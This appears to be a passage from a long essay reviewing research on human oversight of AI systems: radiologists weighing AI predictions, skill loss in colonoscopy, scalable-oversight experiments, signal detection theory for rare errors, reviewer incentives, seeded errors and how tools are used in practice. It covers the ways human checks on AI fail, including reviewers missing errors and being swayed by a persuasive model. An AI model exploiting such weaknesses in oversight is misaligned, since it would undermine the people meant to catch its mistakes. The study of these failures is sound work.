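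Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would justify multiplying the odds by four. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to the radiologist, the estimate should rise to 50%. It should stay at 20% if the prediction was based only on the same faint shadow the radiologist had already seen. The estimated weights imply that the radiologist would say about 30%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

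People can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. An AI estimate of 30% is worrying if only one patient in ten has the condition, but it may reassure a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow and knows that the AI examined it too. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, participants raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

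The average participant undervalued the AI, so the warning about automation bias in Article 14 would have addressed the wrong mistake. Advice to trust the AI more could also backfire. In the example above, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still treated its evidence as independent would say 50%, even when the right answer was 20%. These radiologists didn't understand how much the AI's information overlapped with theirs, and understanding that takes knowledge of both the data and their own reading.

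Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and newer systems might change which cases should go to each. The researchers did not calculate what share of the AI's errors people caught.

### Guessing where a model fails

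Reviewers who don't know a model's weaknesses have to guess where it will fail. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which saves no work. They later decided it was more realistic to check a selection, and favoured those with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Some chose whatever was easiest or most fun to check.

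These were reasonable guesses, since an unusual answer may well confuse a grading system, but the participants had no record of the AI's mistakes to test them against. If the AI had erred mostly on ordinary answers that deserved partial credit, their selection would have missed most of the errors. A developer who had compared the AI's grades with correct ones could easily have told them which kinds of answers it misgraded.

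### Whether skill fades with use

A reviewer who starts with the right knowledge may lose it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

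Critics have suggested several other explanations. The patients before and after differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

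Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When doctors can rely on a tool for one part of a job, they practise that part less and turn their attention to others. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

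A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

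Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

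I think fading skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it so far is weak. It matters for oversight because a doctor needs unaided skill to find what the AI has missed, and because a study of people who first used the tool an hour earlier can't detect the loss. If the Polish doctors did change their habits while they had the AI, then for a reviewer, who has the AI all day, such a change could be as serious as lost skill.

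### When the model knows more than the reviewer

For some tasks, the reviewer never had enough knowledge. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise an AI on tasks they couldn't do or judge unaided. To test such a method, researchers need a task that is too hard for the supervisor but not for everyone. The usual design is called sandwiching.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a way to test methods of supervising a model, using two groups of people. Non-experts have a goal but can neither do the task nor judge the model's work without help, while experts can judge it reliably. The non-experts supervise the model with the method being tested, and the experts then evaluate the result. The method succeeds if the non-experts get nearly as much out of the model as the experts would have.

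Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants used a chat assistant to answer difficult exam questions, or questions about long stories, against a timer. In the instructions, the researchers encouraged them to ask for quotations and check them, to request the best arguments for and against each answer, and to have the assistant criticise its own replies. They also warned participants that the assistant tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one, so restarting it could help. People using the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone.

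That advantage may have depended on a model weak enough for laypeople to correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies on topics where participants were unlikely to have relevant knowledge that the model lacked. Neither study showed an overall benefit from the help participants received. The help in the second study included AI-written research guidelines, many of which experts judged unhelpful. The model was also already highly accurate, which left people little to add.

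In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written text, and an AI assistant made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, and they judged better when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's also gave better results than relying on either alone. An assistant that finds evidence gives people some of the subject knowledge they lack and leaves the judgment to them, but this works only if they can understand the evidence.

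In all these experiments, someone has to know the right answer so that participants can be scored. The experiments can therefore show that a method helps laypeople catch errors that an expert would recognise. We can only extrapolate from this to whether the method would help experts catch errors that no expert recognises. Without known answers, it would be hard to tell a method that worked from one that merely made people more confident in a persuasive model.

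Researchers can sometimes learn the right answer from later events when experts can't provide it. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which AI imitates human judgment, such as recognising what a picture shows, from those in which it looks for patterns that people may not see, such as predicting who will repay a loan. In the second kind, researchers can wait and see who was right. But the decision often prevents them from observing the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records don't show which refusals a reviewer was wrong to approve.

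### Training and selection

Defenders of oversight recommend training reviewers. Employers can also hire people who know the subject and remove reviewers who do badly. These measures would address much of the criticism if training reliably gave reviewers the knowledge they lack.

The simplest training is a warning that the AI makes mistakes. In an April 2026 experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. Noticing that an AI sometimes makes mistakes is also much easier than identifying which answer is wrong.

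The radiologists misjudged what the AI added despite more thorough preparation. Agarwal and colleagues told them beforehand how the AI worked, how accurate it was and that it saw only the X-ray. The radiologists also looked at 50 example patients with the AI's output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. The paper doesn't mention feedback on which of the AI's predictions for those patients were right, so training with such feedback might work better.

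Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, thinks warnings are not enough. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), she argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea but has not yet published results.

Training with an AI might also build skill in the subject. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better without it than those trained conventionally. But the comparison involved only six doctors, and the less experienced doctors in Norway kept no clear benefit after they stopped using the AI. To protect existing skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off,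 and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The records seem worthwhile even if the practice proves unnecessary, because they would reveal a decline in time to respond.

Selecting reviewers has slightly more support, but the obvious criteria may be the wrong ones. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin (2026), which found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically. An employer could test for this by giving candidates cases with known answers and asking how sure they are of each one. A short trial with the tool itself would be less informative. In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, which is close to what chance would produce if the AI made no difference to anyone, so an employer would need many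 cases per person to find those who truly benefit.

Trainers can teach reviewers only the model failures that somebody has already found. Reviewers who practise on those may become good at catching them without getting any better at catching others.

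## Whether the errors in studies are like the errors in use

Reviewers at work probably meet fewer errors than participants in studies do, and different ones. About 38% of the labels in the clothing study were wrong, as was every grade the Greek teachers saw. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, and few hospitals would keep a tool for head scans with failure rates that high.

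Researchers need reviewers to see roughly 100 errors to estimate, within about ten percentage points, what share they catch. That takes 200 outputs if half are wrong, but 10,000 if one in a hundred is. Many studies therefore use an enriched test set, in which errors or disease are more common than in practice, as tests of radiologists on mammograms often do. This would be harmless if people caught the same share of errors however common the errors were.

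### Ability and threshold

A reviewer's detection rate depends both on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and on how suspicious an output has to look before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. In its simplest version, the suspiciousness of right outputs and that of wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for wrong outputs. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart. The reviewer objects to every output above some threshold of suspiciousness. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

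The threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest, counted upwards from the average for right outputs, is

best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(*R*) ÷ d′

where *R* = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and both mistakes are equally bad. If half the outputs are wrong, *R* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is 1, midway between the two averages. About 84% of wrong outputs look suspicious enough to exceed it. If one output in a hundred is wrong, *R* is 99 and the best threshold rises to 3.3, which only about 10% of wrong outputs exceed.

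| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Errors caught | Objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 5 | Same as a false alarm | 1.7 | 62% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 95% |

The reviewer is equally able in all four rows, but in the third row the reviewer helps very little. Someone who accepts all 10,000 outputs makes 100 mistakes, while this reviewer makes about 95 (90 misses and five false alarms). In the last row, the reviewer catches 84 of the 100 errors but wrongly rejects about 1,570 correct outputs. A hospital might accept that if a false alarm only meant a second look at a scan. But when 19 out of 20 objections are groundless, colleagues may well stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously.

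If reviewers caught 84% of errors in a study where half the outputs were wrong, an employer can't tell from that figure alone whether to expect 84% or 10% at work. If the study also reports false alarms, the employer can calculate d′ and predict the detection rate at other thresholds for flagging an output. That prediction still assumes that reviewers can distinguish errors from correct outputs as well at work as they did in the study.

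### What people do when targets are rare

Real people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, though the change is usually smaller than in the third row. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

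Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.80 in Hedges' *g*), but their d′ did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably either. The average shift is probably somewhat too large, because the biggest shifts tended to come from small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. In most of the experiments, rare targets appeared in 2–5% of displays, so the results are weak evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand outputs.

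Radiologists have shown a similar effect in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of mammograms with cancer at about 1%. Each was read by one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

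Cancers were more common in the laboratory, and the six radiologists knew there that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Their false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), as expected with a stricter threshold, but that difference could be chance. The figures imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. That gap may not be real, since there were only 50 cases of each kind. If it is, something besides the threshold made the radiologists worse at telling cancers from other cases in the clinic. They still caught 70% of the cancers there. They would have caught far fewer if they had thought a miss no worse than a false alarm, so they presumably regarded a missed cancer as much worse.

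Some studies have found little or no effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for an immature type of blood cell adjusted their thresholds only if they received feedback. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, mention eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays in which radiologists who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* gives figures from two studies in which radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on a normal chest X-ray when they thought 30% of the set was abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when they thought 73% was.

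Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when participants learned after every display whether they had been right, and suggest that laboratory experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces without such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people become more willing to report a category as it gets rarer. A doctor who never hears about missed bleeds might therefore adjust less than the search experiments suggest. But the radiologists in the mammogram study missed more cancers in the clinic even though nobody told them about their misses, presumably because long experience had taught them that cancer is rare.

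Telling reviewers that misses are serious probably helps only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when different targets earned different rewards, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

### What the model leaves out

Signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer examines every output and always has the same ability, which isn't true when, for example, the reviewer gets tired. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* traces research on declining performance to radar operators in the Second World War, who became worse at detecting targets within half an hour.

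A decline over a shift need not be due to tiredness, though. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast screening programme. They estimated that the share of cancers radiologists recognised fell from 88.6% at the tenth mammogram in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th, counting only cancers that at least one of two readers had noticed. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Both pairs of figures give a d′ of about 2.8, where d′ measures the ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. The radiologists therefore seem to have become stricter about what counted as suspicious, while their ability stayed about the same. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms may make radiologists expect cancer less.

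People also miss things because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most of the misses to inattention. If they are right, reviewers who only lower their threshold will gain less than the table suggests, because they will still miss some errors through inattention.

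The model also doesn't account for learning. Reviewers who discover a system's weaknesses should get better at spotting its errors, but they have few errors to learn from when the system rarely fails. Nor can a single d′ describe a system that makes some obvious errors and some subtle ones.

### Why a better system may get less effort

Reviewers partly choose how carefully to check a system's work, and checking is less worthwhile when the system is more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic model of this and call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a more general version.

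In their model, an AI gives a wrong output with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses a level of effort *e* between 0 and 1, and catches any error with a probability that rises with effort. The employer can't observe effort and pays a reward *R* for every final output that is correct. In the simplest case, the reviewer catches an error with probability *e*, and effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. The reviewer then chooses *e* to maximise

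*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

and the best choice is *e* = *R* × *p*. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to offer a reward of 8 per correct output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Nearly all this money pays for outputs that would have been correct anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any formula that bases pay only on whether final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The proof does not apply to a bounty for each confirmed correction, because the bounty depends on what the AI got wrong. In the simple case with 1% errors, the bounty would have to be 80, but the employer would pay it on only 0.8% of outputs, at an average cost of 0.64 per output. That average would be the same at any error rate. However, reviewers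 would sometimes work for weeks without earning a bounty, and many would want extra pay for the uncertainty.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager might respond to the paradox by delaying a better AI, accepting its occasional failures without review, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It also warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention. The model assumes this, since its reviewers care only about money and effort. A doctor who dreads missing a bleed has another reason to look carefully, and the model can't be used to estimate how strong that reason is.

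Experiments support the prediction that effort falls, but their results differ on how much harm this does. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with recommendations from an AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports that in this experiment more precise AI advice reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher when the advice was less precise.

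Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a smaller effect in their own experiment, which asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants judged 30 statements each, could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw how likely each statement was to be true according to GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

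Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. In a second stage, new participants put in about a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimates than when they didn't. The drop in effort had little effect on the quality of their own information. The researchers estimate that people's own judgment, before they combined it with the AI's, would have been right 0.1 percentage points less often overall and 2.7 points less often on statements the AI rated as probably false. People's overconfidence in their own information did more damage, and correcting it would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points.

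Participants reasonably saved their effort for uncertain statements, because the AI's estimates were a good guide to where it might be wrong. With a system that is often confident and wrong, the same habit would lead people away from its errors. Participants also learned the right answer after each statement, which reviewers seldom do. The experiment also differs from the case in Bastani and Cachon's paradox, which concerns a system that is hardly ever wrong. The experiment varied the AI's confidence from one statement to the next, and GPT-4o was wrong about more than a quarter of the statements.

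### Planted, natural, obvious and plausible errors

Researchers often plant errors by altering a correct output or deciding in advance which outputs will be wrong. This gives them as many errors as they need and a known right answer for each. But they decide how noticeable the errors are, and they can plant only the kinds they have thought of. A deployed system's natural errors are the ones its developers failed to notice or couldn't fix.

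Suppose half of a tool's errors on head scans are obvious, such as a highlighted region outside the skull, and half are plausible, such as a clean result for a scan with a faint bleed. A doctor who has a d′ of 3 for the obvious errors and 1 for the plausible ones, and who objects at a threshold of 1, will catch about 98% of the obvious errors and 50% of the plausible ones, or 74% overall. If the developers then fix all the obvious errors, the tool will make fewer errors, but the doctor's detection rate will fall to 50%, even though the doctor's ability, effort and threshold haven't changed. With an AI agent, some defects may leave no visible sign in the finished work.

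Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to errors they know about. They expected people to be put off more by the AI tool's failures on simple diagrams than by its failures on complex ones. After watching the tool's ten attempts, participants offered an average of 23 cents to use it if it had failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents if it had failed on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers told participants how often the tool had failed, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have noticed the failures themselves.

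Studies of natural errors may instead rely on a wrong answer key, a problem that gets worse as AI improves. The fact-checking researchers later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on the same kind of statements, and its answers differed from the official ones on 13.6% of them. They checked 20 of these disagreements by hand. In 12, the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous, and the other eight were mistakes by the AI. A reviewer who accepted the AI's answer in those 12 cases would have appeared to miss an error each time.

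### Seeded errors and selective review

Defenders of oversight can reply that if people grow careless because errors are rare, employers can plant extra errors in real work. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, compulsory in many countries, that projects images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. The paper cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Performance data from American airports are secret, so outsiders can't easily find out which settings of the system work best.

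Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for letters. In one experiment, adding 50 displays with known targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. It helped even when nobody told participants which displays had been added, so the main benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common. But in an experiment with two possible targets, seeding only one of them did not improve detection of the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often. Seeding only familiar errors may therefore prepare reviewers for new ones no better than training on familiar errors does.

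Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only short periods of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. These periods also increased false alarms, which suggests a lower threshold for reporting a target more than a better ability to detect one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

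In theory, seeding can also solve the incentive problem. Yin and colleagues propose that an employer deliberately show a wrong AI output on a small share of tasks and pay a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one. In the simple case, effort equals that share times the bonus. With 5% of tasks seeded and a bonus of 16, effort is 0.8 whether the AI is wrong once in ten outputs or once in a million. This works only if reviewers can't tell seeded tasks from ordinary ones. Manufactured errors are easy to produce but may look artificial. Genuine past errors look natural, but they may be scarce and, after an update, may no longer resemble the system's current errors. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations, without human reviewers.

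Seeding also needs a safeguard so that seeded errors that reviewers miss don't reach patients or customers. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official reports, which took considerable work. They suggest that hospitals could use the same method routinely to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. An employer that seeded errors into an AI system's output could measure how often reviewers catch them under ordinary working conditions, though only for the kinds of error it had seeded.

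Selective review sends people only doubtful outputs, so errors are more common among the outputs they see. The earlier reviewer, who has a d′ of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, catches about 10% of errors when one output in a hundred is wrong. Suppose the system can flag 4% of its outputs as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. One flagged output in five is then wrong, and the reviewer catches 62% of the errors among them. This is about half of all the system's errors, found by reviewing only 4% of its outputs. However, nobody reviews the 20% of errors that the system was confident about. The calculation also assumes that doubtful outputs are no harder for people to judge than others, but participants in the fact-checking experiment found them slightly harder.

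That experiment provides some direct evidence for selective review. When people judged every statement with the AI's help, they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with about 73.3% for the AI alone. When the AI decided the statements it was fairly sure about and people judged the rest, accuracy was 74.9%. This gain came largely from stopping people from overruling the AI when it was confident, and restored attention explains little of it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but human judgment would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own accuracy.

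## Whether tools are used as their designers intended

Reviewers may know enough to catch an error and still miss it because they give the tool little attention. The designers of a head-scan tool might expect the doctor to examine each highlighted region, while a busy doctor may only glance at the stated probability. Studies can easily miss this if researchers ask people to study an explanation or sit beside them as they work, because the results then show what the tool does for attentive users. The DataDebugger expert worked in a session that the developers guided, so nobody knows how he would have used the map on his own.

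Tools can perform much worse in use than in tests. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who prompted them did worse than with a Google search. The volunteers were laypeople, but professionals also use tools in ways that designers don't expect.

### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

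A proxy task stands in for the real task in a study. In studies of AI explanations, a common one is forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from proxy tasks hold when people make the decision themselves.

In one study, participants looked at 24 pictures of plates of food and were asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI also gave answers, and got a quarter of the plates wrong. For half of the plates, its answer came with four other plates that it treated as similar. For the other half, its answer came with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

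In the first online experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people gave their own answer. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding about the food |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred the examples to the ingredient lists | 62% | 37% |
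| Right answers when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who decided correctly about the food when the AI was wrong must have rejected its recommendation. The 63% and 48% are therefore the rates at which people detected the AI's errors. The prediction scores did not show this difference. People's preferences while deciding were misleading, because they favoured the ingredient lists, with which they caught fewer errors. Preferences in the prediction task did favour the better design, but a designer could not have known that. The researchers repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

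Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but someone deciding about food can accept the recommendation without reading the explanation. People in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those in the second may have agreed with the AI to avoid that work.

The researchers also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same food decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the prediction task had. Eleven people are too few to establish a preference. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay attention to them. If so, asking people to think aloud, a standard way of testing interfaces, changes the behaviour that testers are trying to observe.

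Even the second experiment was far from real work. Crowdworkers spent about ten minutes on it, and without the AI they were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) criticises studies in which crowdworkers do tasks they have no stake in, such as deciding college admissions, because they make less effort than the intended users would. Studies with very realistic tasks typically had the most consistent findings. Laboratory studies can therefore make people pay too much attention to a tool, by forcing them to study it, or too little, by giving them no reason to care about the answer.

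The food results also cover only two kinds of explanation for one decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two other experiments and found that the value of explanations differed substantially between tasks. In one task, spotting deceptive hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

Researchers still use forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) concedes that success at it doesn't necessarily help people perform better when working with AI, but defends it as a minimal requirement because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them decide in practice. Forward simulation is a reasonable way to rule out bad explanations, but it can't rank those that pass, and the two designs in the food experiments tied.

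Asking people whether they understand a model is no substitute for testing their understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on measured understanding.

### Data scientists who explained away the faults

Developers build tools for inspecting models with machine-learning experts in mind, so these experts might be expected to use them properly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they commonly faced. The researchers then built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 American census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners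 to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

Eleven data scientists explored the data and model with one of two widely used tools, InterpretML or SHAP. InterpretML builds a model simple enough for a chart to show directly how each input affects the prediction. SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction of a more complex model that has already been built.

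On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

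Several participants used the tool to explain away an oddity. One saw the jump at age 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age and was reassured when the result agreed with the chart, but both used the same altered data. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of their tools because the explanations disappointed them.

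A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools. About half saw charts on which the researchers had swapped input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as people who saw the real charts did. Across both groups, about two thirds thought it was ready. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on the charts of individual predictions represented, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart.

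People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat more accurate in reading the charts and somewhat less willing to deploy the model. But survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, and nothing depended on their answers.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made a comparison that the earlier study lacked, testing 119 machine-learning practitioners with and without interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. This casts some doubt on the view that experts' success carries over to deployed systems, because many of the studies supporting that view involved people with similar expertise, and most of the papers that Subramonyam and Hullman surveyed did not measure whether a tool helped the model.

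The charts were supposed to raise doubts, but many people used them to justify a decision. When asked in the survey how they would persuade a customer to accept the model, some relied on the charts and on stories they had built around them. Someone who needs a reason to approve a model can find one in almost any plausible chart, and has little incentive to look for problems.

### Workarounds in Thai eye clinics

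Field studies can show how a tool is used in a busy clinic. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and, at the time of the study, had about 200 retinal specialists to check them for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be assessed, sometimes waiting ten weeks for a result. Google Health's AI system could in principle give one within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) spent eight months observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics that used the system.

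The system rejected poor pictures to keep its results accurate. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), reports that nurses often worked in bad light and scanned dozens of patients an hour, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

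The designers intended the quality threshold as a safeguard, but for the nurses it was an obstacle to getting patients their results. Editing a picture may also change the evidence the system receives, which no test on good pictures would reveal.

Some nurses hoped to use the system's results for their own purposes. They told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings, and that the system could prove them right. This could benefit patients when the nurse is right. But a nurse who wants the system's support has a reason to welcome its agreement, which doesn't protect patients if both are wrong.

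The AI can still read pictures accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a system in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system identified 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who re-read every picture as a safety measure. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. These figures don't show how many of the system's misses the specialists caught.

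### How people check language models at work

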